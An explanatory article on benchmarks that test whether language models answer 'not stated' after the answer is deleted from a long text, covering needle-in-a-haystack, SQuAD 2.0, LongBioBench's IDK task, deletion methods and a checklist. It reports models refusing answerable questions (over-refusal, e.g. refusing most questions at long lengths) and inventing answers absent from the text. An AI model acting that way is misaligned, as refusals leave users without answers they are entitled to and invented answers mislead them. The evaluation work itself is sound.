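# Testing whether language models say "not stated" when the answer has been removed from a long context

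## What the test asks of a model

People often give a language model a document and ask it questions about it. The model may miss an answer that is there. It may also supply an answer that the document does not contain, and a reader who has not read the whole document will have trouble noticing the error.

In some tests, the evaluator asks the same question twice, first about a text that contains the answer and then about the same text with the answer deleted. The model passes only if it answers correctly the first time and says the second time that the text does not state the answer.

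Long texts make this harder. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and its context window is the most tokens it can process at one time. A long-context model has a very large window. In late 2023, Claude 2.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a window of 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages by the estimate in Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. By March 2026, the company was selling a window of one million tokens at its ordinary price per token, according to its *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. The newsletter aicentral, in *The million token models*, counted five leading models that reached one million tokens in a single quarter of early 2026, and said that the size of the window now matters less than how well a model uses it.

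### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The best-known test of how well a model uses its context window is the needle-in-a-haystack test. Kamradt (2023) published code for it in *Needle In A Haystack* and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in November 2023. The evaluator places one statement, the needle, inside a long unrelated text, the haystack, and asks a question that the needle answers. The evaluator repeats this with the needle at different depths and with haystacks of different lengths to find where the model starts to answer incorrectly. In the Claude 2.1 run, the haystack consisted of Paul Graham's essays about startups. The needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the question was what the most fun thing to do in San Francisco is.

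Models soon scored almost perfectly on this plain test. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 long-context models on it, using needles such as a sentence giving a "magic number" for some keyword, and on a set of harder tasks. Scores on the plain test were nearly perfect, but on the harder tasks almost all the models did much worse as the text grew, and only half did satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens, a length they were all supposed to handle. Some of the harder tasks added distractors, passages that resemble the needle but do not answer the question, such as the magic number for a different keyword. The database company Chroma, which later tested 18 models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, similarly complained that near-perfect needle scores had led people to expect consistent performance on long texts, even though the test involves only simple retrieval.

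The plain test also doesn't measure whether a model will say "not stated", because every question has an answer in the haystack. Harder retrieval tasks do not fix this. A program that always returned the sentence most similar to the question would do very well, and it would still return a sentence if someone removed the needle. A model can therefore score high on the test and still often invent answers when the text contains none.

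The score also combines different kinds of failure. Claude 2.1 often replied to the San Francisco question that the essays gave no definitive answer, and each such reply counted as a miss, just as a made-up tourist tip would have. Anthropic reproduced the behaviour by inserting a sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" into a long spending bill. The model detected the sentence but still tended not to treat the holiday as real. Anthropic attributed this to training against unsupported claims, which had made the model less likely to rely on a sentence that looked out of place.

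Anthropic's remedy was to begin the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", which raised the score on the original test from 27% to 98%. Anthropic reported no run with the needle removed, so we can't tell whether the same opening would have led the model to quote an irrelevant sentence about San Francisco as if it were the answer. Hsieh and colleagues also supplied the opening of the answer in all their tasks, partly to stop models from refusing. That is sensible for measuring search alone, but it suppresses the reply that would be correct if the answer were missing.

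A model can be good at finding facts in documents and still often invent answers that the documents don't contain. For *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2026) generated leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from a database of fictional facts. Because the database recorded what each document contained and lacked, Roig could also ask about people who appeared nowhere in the documents, or about the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. A larger study of 35 open-weight models, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), compared two that were almost equally good at finding facts in 32,000 tokens of documents. GLM 4.5 Air scored 91.5% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.2%. When the documents contained no answer, GLM 4.5 Air invented one 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 49.5% of the time. Each figure is the model's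 best result on that measure across four randomness settings.

### Unanswerable questions since SQuAD 2.0

The worry that guaranteed answers reward guessing is older than long-context models. In the first version of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a program had to pick out the words in a paragraph that answered a question, and the answer was always there. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) pointed out that a program could therefore choose whichever words seemed most related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported them as an answer. The paper introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer.

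Paid workers wrote these questions by hand. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales but doesn't name it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. A program that looks for the nearest name of a law will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Roughly half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, from both programs and people, exactly matched the plausible wrong answer.

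Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three programs. The best scored 85.8 F1 on the first version of SQuAD. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. The same design scored 66.3 when it was retrained and tested on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. A program that refused every question would have scored 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions had no answer and a refusal earned full marks on each of them.

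Rajpurkar and colleagues also made unanswerable questions automatically, by swapping names, numbers and antonyms in existing questions or by pairing a question with a different paragraph. These were much easier, with the best score at least 15 points higher than on the handwritten set. Other automatic methods, including deleting sentences, may also make the test too easy if they are crude.

Later work applied the idea to language models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced a set of 1,032 unanswerable questions, collected from websites such as Quora, alongside 2,337 answerable ones. Three annotators had to agree that a question was unanswerable before it was included. However, a model could be good at recognising questions that science has not settled and still be poor at recognising that a particular lease doesn't contain an answer. Two benchmarks that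 *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) places in this line of work are closer to the lease example. RGB (2024) requires a model to abstain when a search has returned only irrelevant documents. FaithEval (2025) found that models gave answers from texts that held no evidence for them.

SQuAD 2.0 kept the paragraph and changed the question. If a model does well on an answerable question and badly on an unanswerable one, the cause could be either the different wording or the missing answer. Hand-written questions also contain mistakes. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7% of a sample of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered. Keeping the question and changing the text avoids the first problem. It also reduces the second, provided that the answer appeared only in the deleted passage.

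### One question over two texts

In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built cases of this kind for LongBioBench, a benchmark of fictional biographies. One biography might contain the sentence "The hobby of P1 is dandyism", where P1 stands for a person's full name. The text also includes many other biographies that mention other people's hobbies. The evaluator asks for the hobby of P1, and the right answer is dandyism. This version of the text, which still contains the answer, is the intact context.

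Next the evaluator deletes only the sentence about dandyism, which produces the answer-removed context. This context still contains P1's birthplace and university, along with the other people's hobbies, which now act as distractors. The evaluator asks for P1's hobby again in the same words. P1 does not exist outside the benchmark, so the model cannot have learned the hobby in training, and the only right reply is that the text does not state it. "Mycology" would be a false answer whether the model took it from someone else's biography or made it up. "Dandyism" would also be false, since the text no longer supports it.

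A pair is one question asked about both versions of the text. Here, a "refusal" means a reply that the answer is not stated or not known, rather than a model declining a dangerous request.

Given the intact context, the model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or refuse. When the answer has been removed from the context, the model can only refuse or invent one. The table counts each combination of these outcomes across 100 pairs of contexts, using numbers made up for illustration.

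| Reply on the intact context | Refusal on the answer-removed context | Invented answer on the answer-removed context | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right answer | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Refusal | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

A needle-in-a-haystack test would count all 80 pairs in the top row as successes. In 20 of them, however, the model gave the correct hobby when the context included it but still named a hobby when it had been removed. In another 9 pairs, the model refused both times. Its refusal on the answer-removed context was correct, but it is weak evidence that the model detected the missing answer, because it also refused when the answer was present.

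Five measures follow from the table:

- Answer accuracy (A) is the share of intact contexts on which the model gives the right answer. Here it is 80%.
- The false refusal rate (F) is the share of intact contexts on which the model refuses although the answer is there. Here it is 10%. The wrong answers make up the remaining 10%, which is why A and F need not add up to 100%.
- Refusal accuracy (R) is the share of answer-removed contexts on which the model refuses, here 73%.
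- The false answer rate is the share of answer-removed contexts on which the model gives an answer anyway. It is always 100% minus R, so here it is 27%.
- Joint accuracy (J) is the share of pairs in which the model is right on both versions. Only the top left cell counts, which gives 60%.

To calculate J, the evaluator has to match the two replies to each question, because the totals for the two halves do not show which successes belong to the same pair. J cannot be calculated from Roig's figures for GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B, because the questions with answers were not the same as the questions without them.

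A model that always refuses gets an R of 100% but an A of 0%, because it never answers. A model that never refuses can still get a high A, but its R is 0% because it invents an answer whenever the context doesn't contain one. Both models have a J of 0%.

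## A worked case: the "I don't know" task in LongBioBench

The question about dandyism comes from LongBioBench, which has 15 tasks. Most test whether a model can find facts in the text or reason about them. The IDK ("I don't know") task consists of pairs like the one about dandyism, and its score is the joint accuracy.

### Building the biographies

Yang and colleagues built LongBioBench because they saw faults in both usual kinds of long-context test. Real documents are hard to control, and a model may already have seen them in training. Needle-in-a-haystack tests are easy to control, but the needle is often unrelated to the surrounding text, which may make it easier to spot. In LongBioBench, the needle and the haystack are the same kind of text.

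A program first generates fictional people. It gives each one a unique full name by combining 100 first names, 100 middle names and 100 last names, enough for a million combinations. It also randomly picks each person's birthdate (between 1950 and 2001), birthplace, hobby, university, major and the city where they work. The list of work cities has 300 entries, so a model that guessed from the list without reading the text would be right about once in 300 tries.

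The program then writes each attribute into a template sentence. The six sentences of a biography always come in the same order and together average about 105 tokens. To make a long text, the program strings biographies together until it reaches the target length, and inserts the biography that the question is about at a chosen depth. The texts range from 2K tokens (about 15 biographies) to 128K tokens (about 1,249).

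At 128K, a question about one person's hobby can have more than a thousand distractors, all built from the same template as the needle. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of these distractors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a small Alibaba model with a window of about a million tokens. When they kept the length fixed and raised the share of biographies that stated the same attribute, accuracy fell. They also replaced the other biographies with Paul Graham's essays, the haystack that Kamradt used. The model did 7.9% worse among biographies than among essays on simple retrieval, and the gap reached 88.9% on harder tasks. The answer was in the text in all these experiments, so they show that distractors make the search harder but do not measure whether distractors also make a model more likely to answer when it should refuse.

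Each test set has 800 questions, so a score near 50% has a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. The models use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so a repeated run should give the same reply. A program grades the replies by exact match with the expected answer.

Yang and colleagues published the script that generates the data, along with a sample. Anyone can use the script to make new biographies, so later models need not be tested on answers that might have been in their training data.

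### Deleting one sentence

The IDK task builds on Standard, the easiest task in LongBioBench. Each Standard question is about one attribute of one person and is worded much like the sentence that answers it. The evaluator deletes that sentence to make the answer-removed context. The prompt instructs the model to reply "The answer is not explicitly stated" if the answer is not stated in the text or the model does not know it.

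Yang and colleagues decided against the simpler test of deleting the answers and counting the refusals. They had noticed that weaker models tend to refuse every question when the task gets harder, for example when the text is longer, and such models would score well on refusal accuracy alone.

They mention the over-refusal but give no refusal rates with it, so a reader can't tell which models did this, at what length, or how often. Their results don't show this either. The benchmark's code repository lists three measures for the IDK task: answer accuracy, refusal accuracy, and an "all-accuracy" that requires both. These correspond to A, R and J, and none of them is the false refusal rate, F. Refusing on an intact context lowers a model's answer accuracy by the same amount as naming the wrong hobby. To find F, an evaluator has to count the refusals among the intact-context replies, which the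 script saves.

The prompt used with the intact context also matters. The paper's appendix prints a single prompt for the IDK task, with a slot for the text. If the evaluator uses it for both versions, the model has the same permission to refuse each time, and a model that refuses too readily will fail the intact half. But the appendix also describes the score as "a combination of standard retrieval and uncertainty expression". This could mean that the intact half reuses the Standard task's prompt, which asks for only the answer and does not mention refusing. A model might then answer on the intact context and refuse on the other only because the instructions differed. The pass rule, which was designed to catch over-refusal, would then catch much less of it. Anyone who reruns the test should use one prompt for both versions and report that they did.

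The choice of sentence to delete can affect the score too. In a related task that asks for two facts, three of the models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were best at finding birthdates, which are numbers, and worse at finding attributes that are words. These models would probably fail the intact half more often on a question about a hobby than on one about a birthdate. If a new test set contained more questions about birthdates, their joint accuracy could rise without any change in how they handle missing answers.

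### Scores at 64K and 128K

Yang and colleagues tested 18 models released between May 2024 and April 2025. Most have downloadable weights, and these range from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Three are from OpenAI. They left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost.

LongBioBench groups IDK with a citation task under the heading of trustworthiness. In the citation task, each biography has a number, and the model must give the number of the biography that supports its answer. No model scored above 90% on trustworthiness, and most scored lower as the texts grew longer. The table gives some of the scores from the benchmark's repository. "Understanding" covers four retrieval tasks, Standard and three harder ones, all with the answer present.

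| Model | Understanding, 64K | Trustworthiness, 64K | Understanding, 128K | Trustworthiness, 128K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | – | – | 98.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 71.2 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 94.0 | 60.2 | 87.1 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.6 | 90.0 | 50.5 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 90.9 | 89.0 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 84.3 | 81.8 | 9.8 | 8.3 |

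GPT-4o scored highest of all the models on understanding but 34.2 points lower than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on trustworthiness. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o often made up hobbies after the evaluator had deleted them. GPT-4o may instead have cited the wrong biographies, or cited the right ones in the wrong format, since the citation prompt requires square brackets.

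How much we can infer about IDK from the column depends on how it combines the two tasks. If it is a plain average of one IDK score and one citation score, GPT-4o's 54.6 is compatible with any IDK score from 9.2 to 100, while GPT-4o-mini's 88.8 requires both of its scores to be at least 77.6. Llama-3.1-70B's IDK score would be at least 78.0 at 64K and at most 58.2 at 128K, a fall of at least 19.8 points. However, the benchmark runs the citation task in two versions, with one fact and with two. If each version counts as much as IDK does, we can no longer conclude that Llama-3.1-70B's IDK score fell at all.

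The trustworthiness score probably fell because the model had become much worse at finding information. Its understanding score dropped from 90.9 to 32.2 over the same doubling of context length, and a model that can't find the hobby when it is in the context fails the pair, even if it correctly refuses to answer when the hobby has been removed. Llama-3.3-70B's scores collapsed in the same way. Either model may have refused nearly every question at 128K or almost none, so the drop in trustworthiness is not good evidence that either became more willing to invent answers.

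The 128K texts also filled the whole context window of 14 of the 18 models, since 128K tokens is about the most their developers say they can take. Three of those 14 lost more than 50 points of trustworthiness between 64K and 128K, while none of the other four, which have windows of at least half a million tokens, lost more than 20. Yang and colleagues saw a similar drop on other tasks and suggest that the length a model can use may be shorter than the advertised one. Testing at half the advertised length would be a fairer test of refusals, since the model could still search the text.

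Of the 15 models with scores at both 64K and 128K, 14 had lower trustworthiness scores at 128K. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, whose trustworthiness score rose from 60.2 to 71.8 although its understanding score fell from 94.0 to 87.1. It may have refused more often at 128K. If it had been inventing many answers at 64K, extra refusals would have turned some failed pairs into passes, as long as it did not also start refusing when the answer was present. It may also have become better at citing. Separate values of A, R and J would show which of these happened.

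Yang and colleagues report that trustworthiness correlated only weakly with skill at the other tasks. In the repository's figures for 128K, this is true only of the better models. Across all 17 models in that table, the rank correlation between understanding and trustworthiness is 0.83 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), largely because the models that could hardly find anything came last on both. Among the eight models that were best at understanding, the correlation is 0.07, which is a good reason to test the two separately even when a model can do the search.

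### Refusals during long-context training

Yang and colleagues also followed a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, through part of its training. Developers often pretrain a model on short texts, then on longer ones so that it learns to use a larger window. For Qwen2.5-7B, this second stage extended the window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Yang and colleagues tested copies of the model saved between 2,000 and 20,000 steps into the stage, using texts of 32K tokens. These copies had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt included two worked examples.

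Retrieval improved quickly, peaked after 4,000 steps, then slipped a little and levelled off. Most of the reasoning scores stayed at around 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly adjusted the model's rotary position embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text, and added little new ability. Trustworthiness declined steadily, as the model got worse at citing the right biography and at refusing when the answer was missing.

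This decline is more informative than the one in Llama-3.1-70B because here the model could still search. A minus J is the share of pairs on which a model gives the right answer and then invents one after the evaluator deletes it. In the made-up table of 100 pairs, it was 20%. If A holds steady while J falls, that share grows. If the model did about as well on the intact half of IDK as on the ordinary retrieval tasks, it was learning to find hobbies while becoming more likely to invent one that was not there. The pass rule penalises both this error and its opposite, the over-refusal that Yang and colleagues saw in weaker models.

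Yang and colleagues take the decline as a sign that models need further training after this stage, for example with human feedback, to handle missing information well. The scores of the released models are consistent with that reading. At 128K, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 14.6 on trustworthiness, while Alibaba's version with a million-token window, released four months later, scored 71.8. More long-context training therefore does not have to make the finished model less trustworthy. The comparison is loose, though, because the ordinary version was also far worse at finding facts in texts of that length, with an understanding score of 15.4. The decline itself was measured in only one model, with seven billion parameters, at one length.

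### Refusal rates in two 2026 studies

The models scored in LongBioBench are now between one and a half and two and a half years old. Two studies from 2026 measured refusals with other tests, and their results conflict on the effect of a longer text.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) used questions with a false premise, such as why someone gave up a job they never had. The best reply corrects the mistake, but the models increasingly refused to answer as the texts grew. Claude Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% of them at 128,000, the longest text it was given. Sonnet 5, a larger Claude model, reached 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. The tendency that Yang and colleagues noticed in weaker models therefore seems to exist in much newer and stronger ones, though at greater lengths for Sonnet 5. The comparison is not exact, because a question with a false premise has no ordinary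 right answer to miss, so refusing it is less of a failure than refusing a question whose answer is in the text.

The same study also asked about facts that were absent from the text and counted every refusal as correct. The study acknowledges in a footnote that this score cannot distinguish a model that checked for the fact from one that refuses every question at that length. Judging by the study's refusal rates, blanket refusal is a real possibility for at least one model. Asking the same questions with the facts restored to the text would have shown which models were refusing everything.

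In *ClinTraceBench* (2026), which uses dialogues based on patients' health records, more text led to fewer refusals. One of its tasks has 1,500 questions about facts that the dialogues do not state, so the right reply is always that the information is insufficient. When the four models saw only the patient's last visit, they refused between 88.3% and 99.4% of the time. When they saw the full history, they refused between 69.8% and 90.7% of the time, and each model invented more answers. The difference might arise because a full history contains more facts that resemble the missing one, but the study did not vary the length and the number of similar facts separately.

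*ClinTraceBench* also asked the questions with no patient information. Claude Haiku then never refused, and Claude Sonnet refused only 20.4% of the time, so having a text clearly affected both models' answers. GPT-4o-mini refused 68.5% of the questions with no text and 69.8% with the full history. It would therefore have achieved almost the same seemingly respectable refusal accuracy without the history.

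## Removing the answer without leaving clues

To remove an answer from a context, the evaluator has to decide how much to delete and whether to replace it, then check that the answer is gone. If the answer still appears elsewhere in the text, or the model learned it in training, the evaluator will count a correct reply as an invention, which lowers the score. If the deletion leaves a clue, such as a gap or a missing name, the model can refuse without checking whether the text answers the question, and its refusal accuracy will be too high.

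### How much to delete

LongBioBench deletes only the sentence about P1's hobby, so a search for P1's name still leads to a biography, and the model has to notice that the hobby is missing from it.

Deleting the whole biography makes the test much easier. P1's name then appears nowhere, so a program could refuse whenever it failed to find the name, without looking for a hobby. Such a program could still score well on joint accuracy, because the intact context contains the name and the program would go on to find the answer. Deleting the hobby sentence from every biography also makes the test easier, since the model can no longer mistake another person's hobby for P1's.

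Researchers who study how systems answer questions from databases already separate such cases. *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (2024) distinguishes questions about a kind of information the database doesn't cover from questions about a missing fact. *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (2022) tested three systems and found that they did better when a whole kind of information was missing than when particular entries were.

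A high score on easy deletions may not predict a high score on hard ones. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained small language models to judge whether evidence supports a scientific claim, refutes it or gives too little information. They varied only how they made the "too little information" examples. A model trained on examples with a placeholder instead of evidence recognised other placeholders perfectly. They then tested it on 54 examples, checked by two people, in which the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient. It recognised none of them, and usually judged the claims supported. A model trained on unrelated passages recognised 22% of the same examples, and one trained on passages that shared many words with the claim recognised 69%.

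These models had learned the task from the easy examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handled the hard examples well without such training and failed only after training on placeholders. So an ordinary chat model that passes the whole-biography test might also pass the harder one-sentence test, but the evaluator would have to run that test to find out.

### Deletion, substitution and question swap

The evaluator can also replace a passage, or leave the text alone and change the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) illustrates the options with the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho and another gives Bong's year of birth. Deletion removes the second passage. Substitution replaces it with a passage about an award the film won in 2019. A question swap keeps both passages and asks where the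 director was born, which neither passage states.

Chen and colleagues built pairs of these kinds from six datasets and tested whether simple clues could distinguish the answerable version from the unanswerable one. The table gives the share of pairs in which each clue favoured the answerable version, so 0.5 is chance. A share far below 0.5 is also informative, because the clue then usually favours the unanswerable version. The "question only" and "passages only" columns are for simple classifiers trained on labelled examples. "Word overlap" is the lowest overlap between the question and any passage, with rare words given more weight.

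| Dataset | What changes | Passage count | Question only | Passages only | Word overlap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NeoQA | Passages deleted | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.489 |
| HotpotQA | Passage substituted | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.763 | 0.941 |
| MuSiQue | Passages substituted | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.759 | 0.524 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| New Wikipedia articles | Question | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.939 |
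| IIRC | Question and passages | 0.891 | 0.691 | 0.839 | 0.248 |

When both versions use the same question, its wording can't reveal whether the answer was removed. *Knowing the Store* (2026), which tested questions about records deleted from an AI agent's memory, shows how using different questions can reveal it. The deletions were real, but the questions about the deleted records read differently from the rest, and a classifier could predict the label from the question text alone.

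The number of passages can show that one has been deleted. This was hardly a problem in NeoQA, a set of invented news stories, because each question comes with anywhere from one to 120 articles. Removing one of a thousand biographies would also be hard to notice, but going from two passages to one would be obvious.

Substitution keeps the number of passages fixed but can bring in a passage that is clearly off topic. In HotpotQA, the removed passage typically covered 44.8% of the question's weighted words, while its replacement covered only 4.6%. Chen and colleagues then added the same 20 passages to both versions. The score for telling the versions apart by word overlap fell from 0.941 to 0.510, close to chance, but the classifier that saw only the passages still scored 0.743. Lengthening the context can therefore hide some clues without hiding all of them.

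A language model that has never seen the labels may not use a clue that a trained classifier can find. In *Knowing the Store*, such a model, given only the questions, did no better than chance on one set where the trained classifier did well. A high classifier score is a reason to investigate a clue, but it does not prove that the tested models used it.

The method may also affect how hard the test is. Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna whether the passages were sufficient to answer the questions. On the same pairwise measure, counting equal verdicts as half, it scored 0.676 on the deletion pairs, 0.764 and 0.788 on the two substitution sets, and 0.799 and 0.864 on the two sets with changed questions. Deletion was the hardest, but the datasets also differ in subject and length.

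They also told 12 smaller models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 unanswerable cases from the six datasets, and refused between 0.3% and 29.7% of 300 answerable ones.

### Gaps, edits and length

A substitution can pass a word-overlap check and still read oddly. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used questions that need two passages linked by a name. In the *Parasite* example, its method would replace Bong's name with another person's in the passage with the birth year, so the text would no longer show when the film's director was born. A classifier using features such as length and word overlap could detect a deleted passage (0.922, where 0.5 is chance) but could barely detect a changed name (0.568). On another dataset, however, a language model detected the changed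 names almost perfectly (0.997) using only how probable each passage was on its own.

To separate the effect of the missing answer from the effect of visible editing, Han and colleagues added a control in which they changed the name in both passages, so the text had the same kind of edit but still answered the question. On the HotpotQA dataset, five language models without special training still rated the unedited version as more sufficient in 55% to 80% of pairs, depending on the model. If editing had no effect, the figure would have been 50%. Some of the effect may come from conflict between the changed names and facts in the models' training data. On a different dataset, the effect on one of these models disappeared when the new names were made up.

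The same idea works for deletions. In LongBioBench, deleting the sentence about P1's hobby makes the biography stand out, because it has five sentences instead of the usual six. The evaluator could delete P1's birthplace rather than the hobby and still ask for the hobby. A model that refuses is reacting to the gap, because the hobby is still there. Using this version as the intact context also keeps both versions about the same length. *SELD* (2026) used a control of this kind, comparing the deletion of a key sentence with the deletion of another sentence of equal length.

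Anything that marks the gap makes the test easier. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could list the lines missing from a copy of a document when given both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% F1, although the inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. When Fu and colleagues put a placeholder wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. An evaluator should therefore leave no "[removed]" label, blank line or jump in the numbering. The low scores without placeholders suggest that unmarked deletions are hard to notice, at least for models of that period, though listing missing lines is a different task from answering a question about one of them.

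The evaluator should keep the remaining text in the same order so that the distractors appear at almost the same depth in both versions. A substitute passage should go where the old one was, or the evaluator should shuffle both versions. Chen and colleagues shuffled their HotpotQA passages so that the position of the new passage would not matter. The new passage must not state a false answer to the question, since the model would then be right to report it.

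### Making sure the answer is gone

Searching the new text for the deleted answer and its synonyms can find leftover mentions, but a reader may still be able to work out the answer from other passages. Qiu and colleagues had people check 250 examples that were supposed to contain related but insufficient evidence, and 10.8% were unusable, in some cases because the evidence did settle the claim. *UTILMEM* (2026), a benchmark of memory for long conversations, removes evidence for each question in two steps and keeps the question only if two judge models agree that the answer got worse each time. This catches questions with redundant evidence, but it can still keep a question that is answered correctly after the removal, because an answer can get worse without becoming wrong.

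*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) uses a program to choose what to delete by working out which questions depend on each piece of text. The texts are 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, each with 6 to 38 translated examples from an unfamiliar language. The solver has to work out the rules from the examples and translate new phrases. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti*, the word for "is". If that example is deleted, two questions involve a word that appears in none of the remaining examples.

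For each example, the program counts the questions whose text or correct answer includes a word found in no other example. This count is the example's Question Damage Score. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above zero, so deleting it should leave a question unanswerable. The other 7 had no such example. Majmudar and Filatova made two altered versions of every puzzle, one without the highest-scoring example and one without a randomly chosen example.

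GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were told to use only the examples and to answer "N/A" where these were insufficient. Not counting puzzles on which a model had also abstained before the deletion, GPT-5.4 abstained on none of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini on 2 and Claude on 21. Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so they hardly depended on whether the deleted example mattered.

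On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on an altered version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. It scored higher on 7 of these, including a Cherokee puzzle where its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Gemini could have done this by remembering the published puzzles. But the scores cover whole puzzles, and a deletion usually affects only some of the questions, so Gemini may have got the affected questions wrong both times and done better on others. Scores for only the affected questions would be better evidence of whether it relied on memory.

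The word count is also only approximate. In one of the two Pali questions, the solver must translate *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the puzzle supplies the words for "king", "god" and "village". A solver who has never seen *hoti* could easily guess "The king is the god of the village". The solver must produce *hoti* to answer the other question, and the remaining examples don't supply it. An evaluator who treated both questions as unanswerable would penalise a reasonable inference on the first.

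### Ruling out memory

If the facts are real, a model may give the deleted answer from memory. *SELD* measured how often this happened, using MuSiQue questions that a model had answered correctly from the original text. When the model also gave a usable answer to the unanswerable version, it repeated the correct answer 18.3% to 22.4% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses or inferences from the remaining text.

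The usual precaution is to ask every question without the text and discard those that models get right. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, did this for QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles. They discarded a question if at least two of three models answered it correctly without the article. This removed 49.7% of 3,972 questions, whereas guessing would have removed 15.6%. Another model still got 33% of the remaining questions right without the article, compared with 25% for guessing. LongBioBench avoids most of this problem by using invented people, although a model can still guess a common hobby.

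*MIRAGE* (2026), which tests AI agents on charts and screenshots seen earlier in a conversation, labels each question by the risk that a model could get the answer from a file name, a template or general knowledge. An evaluator can use such labels to check whether the high-risk questions account for a model's score.

### Hiding how many answers are missing

If it is clear that exactly one of five questions has no answer, a model can answer the four easiest and refuse the last. Eltahir and colleagues avoid this with a method they call answer pooling. They take five QuALITY questions about the same article, each with four answer options, and mix all 20 options into one list. The model has to match each question to an option, using no option twice. They then delete the correct answers to two of the questions, leaving 18 options. The model is allowed to reply "none" but isn't told how often that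 applies. A model that assumed four options per question might work out that two were missing, but not which two questions were affected.

The wrong options written for those two questions stay in the list, along with the correct answers to the other three, so many options could mislead the model. Eltahir and colleagues tested 11 models this way. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 16.7% of the unanswerable questions, the lowest rate, and Qwen3-8B answered 99.8%. Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights answered at least 87%. Accuracy on the answerable questions poorly predicted how often a model answered the unanswerable ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got about 75% of the answerable questions right, but they answered 27.8% and 69.8% of the unanswerable ones.

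When the options are mixed, an option written for one question may also answer another. Three models screened the lists for such overlaps, and at least two of them named a second possible answer for 7.5% of the questions. When Eltahir and colleagues left out every group that contained such a question, the gap between the two Gemini models stayed about the same.

Pooling removes the answer from the options but leaves it in the article, so a model can find the right answer, see that it isn't on the list and reply "none". In LongBioBench the answer is missing from the text itself, so the model has to search the text and conclude that the answer isn't there. A model that rarely gives false answers with pooling may still give them often when the evaluator removes the answer from a long text.

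### A checklist for answer-removed datasets

| Check | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare the wording of the question in the two versions. | Differences in wording reveal which question has no answer. |
| Search the answer-removed context for the person or thing in the question. | A missing name makes refusal easy. |
| Look for similar facts about other people or things. | Without distractors, the model has no tempting wrong answer to reject. |
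| Compare length, passage count, numbering and position. | A visible gap or a shorter text gives the deletion away. |
| Delete an irrelevant sentence and ask the same question. | The model refuses because the text looks edited. |
| Train a simple classifier on the texts without the questions. | The editing left a pattern that identifies the altered texts. |
| Search for the answer and its synonyms, then have people read a sample. | The answer is still stated or can be inferred, so the test penalises correct replies. |
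| Ask each question with no text. | The model knows or can guess the answer. |
| Read the prompt for hints about how many answers are missing. | The model can work out how often to refuse. |

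## Wording the instruction and grading the reply

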